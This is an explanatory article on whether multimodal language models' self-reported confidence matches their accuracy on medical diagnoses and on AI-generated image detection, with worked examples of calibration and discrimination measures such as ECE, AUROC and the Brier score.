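# Whether multimodal language models' stated confidence tracks their accuracy on diagnoses and on judgements of image authenticity

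## What it means for a stated confidence score to track accuracy

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text. A doctor can give one an X-ray of a child's wrist, ask whether it shows a fracture, and ask how sure the model is. If it answers "fracture" and adds "confidence 90", the 90 is its stated confidence, the number or grade a model writes when asked how sure it is of its answer. How much to trust that number depends on whether, over many such answers, those marked 90 are right about nine times in ten, and whether they are right more often than those marked 60.

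In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on children's wrist X-rays from the University Hospital Graz. In August and September 2025, they gave the models one image at a time and asked for a yes-or-no fracture label, up to three boxes marking the fracture's location, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. They could check the answers against fractures that expert radiologists had already marked. Children's wrist X-rays are difficult even for trained readers because growth plates, the zones where young bones lengthen, can look like fractures.

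In papers on this subject, "vision-language model", "VLM" and "MLLM" (multimodal large language model) usually mean a multimodal model, and "verbalised" or "self-reported" confidence means stated confidence. Some systems that handle both images and text cannot state a confidence because they do not write answers. *From large language models to multimodal AI*, a 2025 review of generative AI in medicine, separates these systems, which only match pictures with text, from models that feed both into a language model and write an answer.

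### Where the number comes from

The 90 is generated text, not a measurement. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, contrast this with older image classifiers, which give an explicit probability for each class with every prediction. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to how probable it is given the image and the preceding text. It produces the 90 after "confidence" in the same way as it produced the word "fracture".

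The model computes a probability for every token it might write next, and a researcher with access to its internals can read these probabilities out. The probability of the token "fracture" is a different quantity from the 90 the model writes as its confidence, and the two can differ. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) records both for the same answers. A model may also fail to give a usable score. In the paper's pilot, a small model called SmolVLM produced a score that software could read on only one of five trial questions, even with the best of three prompts.

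The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work suggesting that a model's stated confidence scores imitate how people write about certainty in the training text and do not reflect the model's real uncertainty. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, a study of models answering questions about medical images, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) warn that a stated score may mix real uncertainty with instruction-following, because the model gives a number when the prompt asks for one.

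Evidence from inside the models suggests that stated confidence is more than imitation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) mainly studied the company's own Gemma 3 27B, using text questions without images. They found information about confidence in the model's internal state just after the answer, before the model wrote its rating. When they transplanted that state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The internal state also explained variation in the stated scores that token probabilities could not. In that model, at least, the score draws on some evaluation of the answer. Only comparing scores with the truth can show whether that evaluation is reliable for wrist diagnoses.

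### Diagnostic and authenticity judgements

How easy it is to establish the correct answer depends on the question. A diagnostic judgement is about what disease, injury or finding an image shows, so it has to be checked against the patient's actual condition. *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a 2020 primer, lists the usual ways to do this: examining tissue under a microscope (histopathology), follow-up examinations, a different imaging method such as MRI, or what later happened to the patient. When none of these is available, experts decide from the image, and their method of deciding matters. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared single radiologists, a majority vote, and a panel that discussed its disagreements on the same 1,100 chest X-rays.

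Specialists' diagnoses can differ from the pathology report for the same patient. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a 2026 study of eye tumours, therefore used the pathology report as the main standard and treated agreement with three specialists, who had not seen that report, as a separate outcome. If a model's confidence is instead checked against a panel's opinion, "right nine times in ten" means "agrees with the panel nine times in ten", and a model could achieve that while sharing the panel's mistakes.

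Diagnoses also tend to have many possible answers. The wrist question had two, but Han and colleagues used ultrasound quiz cases with five options each, and asked for a letter from A to E plus a percentage. Without a list of options, a model can name any condition, and some wrong answers are much worse than others. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians agreed on the most probable diagnosis for each image of a patient's mouth, then sorted the model's wrong answers into plausible and implausible ones. A test that only counts right and wrong answers penalises a model equally for giving 80% confidence to a plausible wrong diagnosis or to an implausible one.

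In an authenticity judgement, a model decides whether an image is a real photograph or scan or was made by an AI system. The correct answer depends on how the image was made, so no panel has to agree on it. For *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took 70 real portrait photographs and had ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 each generate a counterpart of every one, so they knew which portraits were fake. Models then saw the portraits one at a time and returned "REAL" or "AI", a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason.

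The number of possible answers affects which confidence scores make sense. With five equally likely options, a blind guess is right one time in five, so its confidence should be 20. With two options, as in a yes-or-no question about a fracture, a guess is right half the time. A score below 50 then makes little sense, because a model that gives its own answer 30 should have chosen the other one. The score also applies to the answer given, so "no fracture, confidence 90" means that about one in ten such wrists would turn out to be broken, not nine in ten.

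A model can be asked both to diagnose an image and to judge whether it is real. *GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) used 60 chest X-rays, half of them real and half produced by an image generator from written radiology reports. Sixteen radiologists and six multimodal models first interpreted the images without knowing that any were synthetic. In a separate task, they judged which were real. The models also rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). The synthetic images are known with certainty to be synthetic, but a diagnosis based on one can't be checked by re-examining the patient, because there is no patient.

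In such radiology studies, a person who interprets the images, usually a radiologist, is called a reader. The term is standard enough that the FDA, the US regulator, uses "reader studies" and "reader performance" in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities on scans.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

With a truth in hand, three properties need separating, because people often run them together.

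Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, whether or not the model states any confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a model that assigns 90% confidence to its answers should be right about 90% of the time. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of how high the scores are overall. Psychologists call this property "metacognitive sensitivity" when they study it in people, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) applies the term to language models.

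Any of the three can occur without the other two. Imagine three models, each of which answers "fracture" or "no fracture" for the same 100 wrists:

| What the model has | Right answers out of 100 | Confidence it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 95 | 50 every time |
| Calibration only | 50 | 50 every time |
| Discrimination only | 50 | 100 when right, 99 when wrong |

The accurate model reads wrists very well, but a doctor who relied on its confidence scores of 50 would discard good answers. The calibrated model is right about half the time, so 50 is the correct score, but its scores don't help a doctor choose which wrists to look at again. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) is the source of the pattern in which a model gives 100 when it is right and 99 when it is wrong. A doctor who knew about this pattern could identify every error,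 but one who took a 99 at face value would accept a wrong answer every time.

A stated confidence score fully tracks accuracy when it has both calibration and discrimination. Medical statisticians distinguished the two long before language models were asked to state their confidence. *Calibration*, a 2019 paper on predicting patients' risks, points out that an algorithm can rank patients well (good discrimination) and still overestimate everyone's risk (poor calibration). It also says researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

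One answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because a confidence of 90 is compatible with the answer being right or wrong. Calibration has to be measured over many answers given at 90, and the result depends on which cases are included. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of broken wrists and 90% of sound ones, and always states a confidence of 90. Haupt and colleagues tested on 500 children with fractures and 500 without. On such a set, this hypothetical model would answer "fracture" 500 times and be right 450 times, so its stated confidence would match its accuracy on those answers. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 wrists are broken, the same model would answer "fracture" 180 times and be right 90 times, which is only half the time. A model that is well calibrated on a test set may therefore be poorly calibrated in a hospital with a different mix of patients.

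Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix. If past cases show that answers given with a confidence of 99 are always wrong, a user can read every 99 as a 0. But Byun and colleagues stress that a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve that order. For example, if a model gives every answer a 90, rescaling can change the number, but every answer will still have the same score.

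### Why it matters in practice

People hope to use the score to decide which cases a human checks. Servajean and Servajean describe a system in which people check only the outputs it reports as unreliable. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 X-rays wrong and a radiologist has time to review 20. If the wrong answers always have the lowest scores, the radiologist catches all 20 errors. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, choosing by score is no better than choosing at random, and the radiologist catches four errors on average. Calibration matters when the hospital has to decide how low a score must be before a person checks the case.

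A score that fails to track accuracy can also do harm, because people act on it. Byun and colleagues give the example of a model that states 90% confidence in a wrong diagnosis, leading the clinician to skip laboratory tests or delay the right treatment. Haupt and colleagues list persistent pain and temporary loss of hand function among the possible results of missing a child's wrist fracture. Doctors may also see scores that nobody has tested. *Between Accessibility and Reliability* (Gan-Or, Ankol and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinicians increasingly have access to general-purpose multimodal models that were neither developed nor formally validated as medical devices.

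Users often have little besides a model's stated confidence to help them judge its answer. Many commercial models exchange only text with the user, as Xuan and colleagues observe, so the user cannot see the token probabilities, and the written score is the most convenient sign of doubt. Steyvers and Peters note that people rely heavily on how certain a model sounds, and that non-experts may be especially easy to sway. A radiologist who distrusts "fracture, confidence 90" can look at the wrist, but someone who checks a profile picture and gets "AI, confidence 95" may have no independent way to verify it. If that answer is wrong, a real person's photograph is taken for a fake.

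## How a model is asked for its confidence

To get a confidence score, researchers send a model an image with a written instruction (the prompt) and use software to extract the score from the reply. Haupt and colleagues sent every wrist X-ray as an unaltered image file through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that let a program query a model. In the prompt, they described a research setting and asked for the label, the boxes and the score in JSON, a format of named fields that software can read. A program extracted the fields and checked that each reply followed the format.

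They also set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model takes the most probable token, so the same image should produce nearly the same reply each time. Han and colleagues had to use 1.0 because users cannot change the temperature of the reasoning models in their study, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. At that setting, the same ultrasound case can produce a different letter, or the same letter with a different percentage, from one run to the next.

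Software cannot read every reply. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five small open models on text questions and dropped the unreadable replies, which were about one in ten in the worst case. If a model gets the format wrong more often on hard questions, dropping those replies makes it look more accurate than it is.

### What the score can look like

The same judgement about a wrist can come back in several forms:

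| Format | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100 | Fracture, confidence 90 |
| Short scale, 1 to 4 | Fracture, confidence 4 |
| Words | Fracture, "likely" |
| Ranked list | Fracture 0.70, normal growth plate 0.20, old injury 0.05 |
| Permission to decline | "I don't know" |

Most studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and some add a short rubric explaining what certain numbers mean. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderately confident and 100 as totally certain. This rubric describes 70 in words but doesn't specify that answers marked 70 should be right seven times in ten. A rubric may also have no visible effect. Haupt and colleagues supplied one, and Gemini 1.5 Pro still wrote 90 for nearly every image.

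Short scales have the advantage that radiologists can use them too. Wong and colleagues' chest X-ray study used four steps, and the radiology benchmark RadLE 2.0 uses five, from 0 to 4. But these ratings have to be converted to probabilities, and the choice of conversion affects measured calibration, though not discrimination. On a four-step scale, spacing the steps evenly from 0% to 100% turns a 4 into 100%, while taking the midpoints of four equal bands turns it into 87.5%. A model that always writes 4 and is right 88% of the time is 12 points overconfident by the first conversion and almost perfectly calibrated by the second.

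Confidence stated in words also has to be converted to numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had models choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They first gave each phrase the probability that 123 people had assigned to it in a social media survey. Then they tried replacing those values with the model's actual accuracy when it used the phrase on a separate set of questions. For GPT-3.5 on science exam questions, this cut the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect) from 0.166 to 0.064, so much of the apparent miscalibration had come from the survey values. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, avoided the problem by putting a number range beside each phrase in the prompt, such as "0.9–1.0" for "Almost certain".

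Letting a model decline to answer changes which answers count towards its measured calibration. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence, declines the 30 hardest of 100 wrist cases and gets 63 of the other 70 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy. If it had to guess on those 30 and got half of them right, its accuracy would fall to 78% while its stated confidence stayed at 90%. On tests of factual knowledge, Xuan and colleagues computed calibration only over the questions a model attempted, so those figures depend partly on how often each model declined. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) separates confidence from the decision to decline by first having models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, and letting them abstain only in later phases.

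### Confidence in the answer or probability of disease

"No fracture, confidence 90" expresses high confidence and a low probability of fracture. Anyone who wants to rank wrists from least to most likely broken, or compare the model with an older image classifier, has to convert the score into a probability of fracture. Haupt and colleagues call the result signed confidence. For a "yes", it is the confidence divided by 100. For a "no", it is 1 minus that:

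- "Fracture, 90" becomes 0.90.
- "No fracture, 60" becomes 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.
- "No fracture, 90" becomes 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, a 10% probability of fracture.

The formula assumes that the number is the model's confidence in the answer it gave. GPT-4o instead gave high numbers with most of its "yes" answers and low numbers with most of its "no" answers, as though the number were already a probability of fracture. The formula therefore turns "no fracture, 10" into 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, which gives a wrist the model called unbroken the same score as one it marked "fracture, 90".

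This mistake could make a very good model appear useless. A model that reads every wrist correctly might write "fracture, 90" or "no fracture, 10", giving the probability of a fracture each time. After conversion, every wrist has a score of 0.90, so the scores no longer separate fractured wrists from intact ones. In Haupt and colleagues' study, the mistake probably concealed little accuracy, since GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels were right for only half the patients. A researcher can spot the problem before conversion if many "no" answers are marked 10, because that number makes no sense as confidence in the chosen answer. The prompt can also prevent the mistake by asking for either "the probability that this wrist is fractured" or "the probability that your label is correct".

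The conversion works only when there are two options. If a model answers one of Han and colleagues' five-option ultrasound cases with "B, 70", the remaining 30% is for the other four diagnoses combined, and the reply does not show how to divide it.

### How many answers, and when the score comes

A model can also be asked for a ranked list of its best guesses, with a probability for each. Asking for several guesses tends to lower the probability the model gives its top one. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's calibration error fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four.

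The position of the score matters because the model can base it only on what comes before. Han and colleagues' format put the answer before the confidence. With the order reversed, the model would give a percentage before writing its answer letter. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a score given before any reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the question, from one given afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right. For a blurred X-ray, the first score might be low, and the second might be higher if the model then describes an obvious fracture.

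Scores given after answering tend to be slightly better than scores given before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on 1,800 text questions per subject area. The later scores were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers in nearly every setting, with the largest gains in mathematics. Asking early takes less computation. The method in *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) produces a score after about 10 tokens, while methods that wait for the answer need hundreds or thousands, and it separates right from wrong answers about as well. A hospital could use such a score to send a case elsewhere without generating the full answer.

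Researchers can also ask for the score in a second message, or in a new conversation where they present the model's answer as a proposal to assess. Xuan and colleagues designed a two-stage version of this for images.

### Where these methods came from

All of these formats began with text-only models. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. They used the model's success rate on each type of problem as the correct confidence. If GPT-3 got 30% of some kind of subtraction right, the training example gave its confidence as 30% or as the second-lowest of five confidence words. After training it on about 10,000 additions and subtractions, they tested it on unfamiliar problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the mean squared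 error of its stated confidence was 22.0 (on a percentage scale), compared with 34.1 for a single fixed confidence carried over from training. On multiplication and division it did no better than the fixed value, with an error of 15.5 compared with 15.3. The study showed that a model could learn to state useful confidence on at least some new problems, though later chat models do so without such training.

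Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, worked mainly with token probabilities. They showed Anthropic's models a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the models assigned to "True". They also tried having a model write how confident it was that it could answer a question, in steps of 10%, but dropped this approach after early experiments brought no major gains. When they let models reject the listed answers by replacing one multiple-choice option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

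A year later, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", with no extra training. On three sets of factual questions, the written probabilities were usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers, often with half the error. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first did not help.

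*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared five prompts, including a plain request, step-by-step reasoning and a ranked list, on tasks from arithmetic to professional law. No prompt did best on every task, and the confidence scores were mostly between 80 and 100, in multiples of 5. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and gave a confidence of 100 every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but that figure is misleading, because identical scores cannot separate wrong answers from right ones.

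Later work on reasoning models contradicts Tian and colleagues' result on step-by-step reasoning. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy does not fully explain the difference, since on one factual test the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got fewer questions right than its counterpart (57% against 64%) but was still better calibrated. Calibration worsened when the researchers removed the passages in which a model tried alternatives or backtracked. Xuan and colleagues found an even wider gap between model types on questions about images. On a test covering many academic subjects, OpenAI's o3, which reasons with images, had a calibration error of 0.047, compared with 0.321 for the non-reasoning GPT-4.1.

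Models still tend to give high, round numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text questions. For each model, three values made up between 78% and 92% of all scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. But clustered scores can now help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues had found that GPT-4 gave right answers a higher score than wrong ones in about 63% of comparisons (ties count half, so chance is 50%). For GPT-5.2 the figure was 88%, on a partly different set of questions.

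### A model and its prompt

Part of that clustering depends on the scale. Dai and Wang found that every model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100, and worst on 0 to 5. For GPT-5.2, switching from 0 to 100 to the 0 to 20 scale gave a small gain, from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 is ideal, and the gain stayed the same when they changed the temperature or the wording. The poor result for 0 to 5 is a reason for caution about the short scales in radiology studies, though this experiment used no images.

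The prompt can affect measured calibration more than the choice of model does. In Tian and colleagues' tests on science questions, the five models' calibration errors ranged from 0.196 to 0.265 when all were given the same prompt. Across different prompts, GPT-3.5's error alone ranged from 0.065 to 0.340, a spread about four times as wide. The error was lowest when the model gave four guesses and their probabilities together, and highest when it gave one guess and rated it in a second message. Someone who tested GPT-3.5 with the four-guess prompt and GPT-4 with a plain request would have concluded that the older model was much better calibrated.

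*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence stayed fairly stable when the prompt used a different scale or different words. It was less stable when the prompt offered a list of phrases to choose from, and in models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. A poor result may therefore be due to the prompt, especially for small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests models with a minimal prompt and cautions that a model that fails might give a valid signal with a fuller prompt.

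Researchers can also put the whole question inside the image instead of typing it. When Xuan and colleagues did this, accuracy and calibration both got worse, even for o3.

Haupt and colleagues gave all three models the same prompt, and they acknowledge that relying on one way of prompting limits their conclusions. The scores were still not comparable, because GPT-4o seems to have given the probability of a fracture, while Gemini almost always gave 90. A prompt that specified which event the number referred to might have changed GPT-4o's scores a lot while leaving Gemini's unchanged.

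## How stated confidence is scored against the answers

Once the prompt makes clear what the number refers to, each case gives a stated confidence, c, between 0 and 1, and an outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every standard measure needs only these two inputs, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and most benchmarks already supply them. Yet developers seldom publish calibration results. The two researchers looked through public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no calibration figures. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside studies, which use different measures, and the choice of measure can decide which model looks better.

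Imagine three models that read the same ten wrist X-rays and each get six right:

| Model | Confidence on its six right answers | Confidence on its four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 every time | 90 every time |
| B | 90 five times, 60 once | 60 every time |
| C | 60 every time | 60 every time |

A radiologist with time to recheck five wrists would want model B, because all four of its errors are among the five answers marked 60. The scores from A and C don't help the radiologist choose which wrists to recheck.

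### The overconfidence gap

The simplest measure subtracts accuracy from average confidence:

overconfidence gap = mean confidence − accuracy

Model A's mean confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 60%, so its gap is +30 percentage points. Model B has the same accuracy but a mean confidence of 75%, so its gap is +15 points. Model C's gap is 0. A negative gap means a model is underconfident.

Overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose model B had written 70 instead of 90, and 50 instead of 60. Its mean confidence would be 60, the same as its accuracy, so its gap would be 0. But it would be right on all the answers it marked 70 and on only one in five of those it marked 50.

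The gap also depends on how a study averages accuracy across different kinds of image. Kim and colleagues subtract balanced accuracy, which gives real photographs half the weight although they made up only 66 of the 198 test portraits. Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI-generated portraits and 51 of the real ones, so its balanced accuracy was 88.6% and its overall accuracy was 92.4%. Using overall accuracy instead, without changing how confidence is averaged, would change its gap by almost four points.

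### Expected calibration error and reliability diagrams

Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common measure of calibration, compares confidence with accuracy inside groups of similar scores. A researcher divides the confidence scale into bins, often ten of equal width, and sorts the answers into them. In each bin, the researcher takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy. ECE is the average of these distances, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

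ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, and accₖ and confₖ are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence.

Model B's answers fall into two bins. The five answers at 90% confidence are all correct, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10. One of the five answers at 60% is correct, which makes the difference 0.40. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. Model A has a single bin and an ECE of 0.30, and model C has an ECE of 0.

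A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Model A has one point, 30 points below the diagonal. Model B has one point slightly above it, at a confidence of 90, and one far below it, at a confidence of 60, so it is slightly underconfident on its best answers and very overconfident on the rest. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

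In many diagrams, every bin is a dot of the same size, whether it holds three answers or three hundred. *Calibrate* (2022), a paper about an interactive tool for such plots, mentions fixing this with larger markers for fuller bins or an error bar on each point.

Model C's ECE of 0 shows the main weakness of the measure. Any model can get an ECE of 0 if all its scores are replaced with its overall accuracy. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, calls this "absurd" because it throws away all the information about individual cases. A model can also get close to 0 by accident on an easy test, as GPT-4 did when it gave 100 as its confidence for every problem in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics set. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can be deceptively low when accuracy is high.

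### Measures of discrimination

The AUROC of confidence measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is an easier way to understand it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes drawing one right and one wrong answer at random and betting that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win:

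AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Model B has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each of the five right answers at 90 has higher confidence than all four wrong answers, which gives 20 points. The right answer at 60 ties with all four, and each tie counts as half a point, which adds 2. AUROC is therefore 22/24, or 0.92. For models A and C, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.50, the same as chance.

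An AUROC below 0.50 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence scores than right ones. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.36 for the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open multimodal model, on a general test of questions about images.

Medical papers often use AUROC differently, to measure the chance that a patient with a disease gets a higher score than a patient without it. Haupt and colleagues' signed confidence is this kind of score because it estimates the probability of a fracture. A model can rank patients well by risk without giving any useful sign of which of its own answers are wrong, so a reader has to check which kind of AUROC a paper reports.

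Some papers simply compare average scores:

difference = mean confidence on right answers − mean confidence on wrong answers

For model B this is 85 − 60 = 25 points, and for the other two it is 0. Kim and colleagues call this difference "resolution". Unlike AUROC, it depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. Servajean and Servajean give the example of a model that writes 100 when right and 99 when wrong, which has a resolution of 1 point but a perfect AUROC of 1.

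Other studies report Spearman correlation, which ranks the answers by confidence and measures how closely the ranks match whether the answers are right or wrong. Model B's correlation is 0.82. Subtracting 30 points from every score would make model B underconfident but leave the correlation unchanged, because only the ranks count. Spearman correlation therefore measures discrimination but not calibration. It is undefined for models A and C because their scores never vary.

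Han and colleagues report measures of both calibration and discrimination for 94 ultrasound cases. For the first confidence score each model gave, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the same Spearman correlation, 0.36, but Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.340 and GPT-5's was 0.176. Gemini 3 Pro had a lower ECE than Claude, 0.208, but also a lower AUROC, 0.53 against 0.71, so which of the two did better depends on the measure used.

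The maximum Spearman correlation between confidence and correctness can be below 1, so a correlation of 0.36 may be stronger than it looks. If every answer has a different confidence score and all the right answers rank above all the wrong ones, the correlation is about 0.87 for a model with 50% accuracy and about 0.52 for a model with 90% accuracy. AUROC would be 1 in both cases, so it is better for comparing models with different accuracies.

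Dai and Wang compare confidence scales using a measure that has an ideal value of 1 and is meant to remove the effect of task difficulty. They take the shares of right and wrong answers for which stated confidence is above a threshold such as 90, convert both to units of the normal distribution, and subtract the second from the first. They then divide the result by a similar figure for the task itself. The method comes from signal detection theory, which also supplies the measures of sensitivity and response bias that researchers use for authenticity judgements.

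### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score takes the distance between confidence and outcome for every single answer, squares it and averages the results:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 90 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong answer at 90 adds 0.81. At 60, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. Model B has five right answers at 90, one right answer at 60 and four wrong answers at 60, so its score is (0.05 + 0.16 + 1.44) / 10 = 0.165. Lower is better, and B beats both of the others:

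| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | +30 points | +15 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Mean confidence, right minus wrong | 0 | 25 points | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.165 | 0.24 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of stated confidence and outcome. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher one.

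Suppose an answer has a true probability p of being right, and the model states c. With probability p the penalty is (1 − c)², and with probability 1 − p it is c². The expected penalty is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model's stated number does not affect the first term, p(1 − p). The second term, (c − p)², is never negative and is zero only when c equals p. So the expected Brier score is lowest when the stated number is the true probability. If p is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60 and 0.33 for stating 90, which are the scores of models C and A respectively.

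The rule loses this property if the penalty is the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring. With p at 0.6, the average penalty would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for stating 60 but only 0.40 for stating 100, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The same check applies to any system that awards points for confidence, including the one in RadLE 2.0.

ECE has a different flaw. It can be perfect even when a model's scores don't show which answers are more likely to be right. If model B had written 100 instead of 90, and 20 instead of 60, each score would match the accuracy of its group and ECE would be 0. Model C writes 60 every time and also has an ECE of 0. The Brier score distinguishes them, at 0.08 for the revised model B and 0.24 for model C.

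To see where a Brier score comes from, researchers can split it into three parts, a method known as the Murphy decomposition:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared distance between confidence and accuracy within each group of equal scores, so lower is better. Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Kim and colleagues use "resolution" for a different quantity. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is now the overall accuracy. For model B, the sum is 0.085 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.165. For model C, reliability and resolution are both 0, so the sum is 0.24.

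Real models can behave like model C. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. It compares recalibrated stated confidence with a score based on consensus in the models' behaviour. Stated confidence had the lower ECE because it stayed close to 28%, but the consensus score had twice the resolution and a better Brier score.

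Because of the uncertainty term, a Brier score also partly measures accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than model B, even though its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Comparing Brier scores between models of very different accuracy can therefore be misleading.

Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good discrimination either. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the text model Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracts the Brier penalty. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The model kept choosing from the same few high numbers, so it rarely tried low ones during training. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence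 was only 9.7% lower.

### Bins, small samples and bunched scores

ECE depends on where a researcher draws the bins. If the scale had only two bins, 0 to 50 and 51 to 100, all of model B's answers would fall in the upper one. Mean confidence there would be 75 and accuracy 60, so ECE would drop from 0.25 to 0.15 with no change in the answers. Merging bins can lower ECE because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another, but it can never raise it.

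The effect is large for language models because their scores bunch at a few values. Dai and Wang calculated ECE for GPT-5.2 on one set of text questions in four ways:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.082 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.095 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.102 |
| 10 with equal numbers of answers | 0.051 |

The highest figure is twice the lowest. The confidence scales ranked in the same order with 10, 15 and 20 bins, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies that use different bins.

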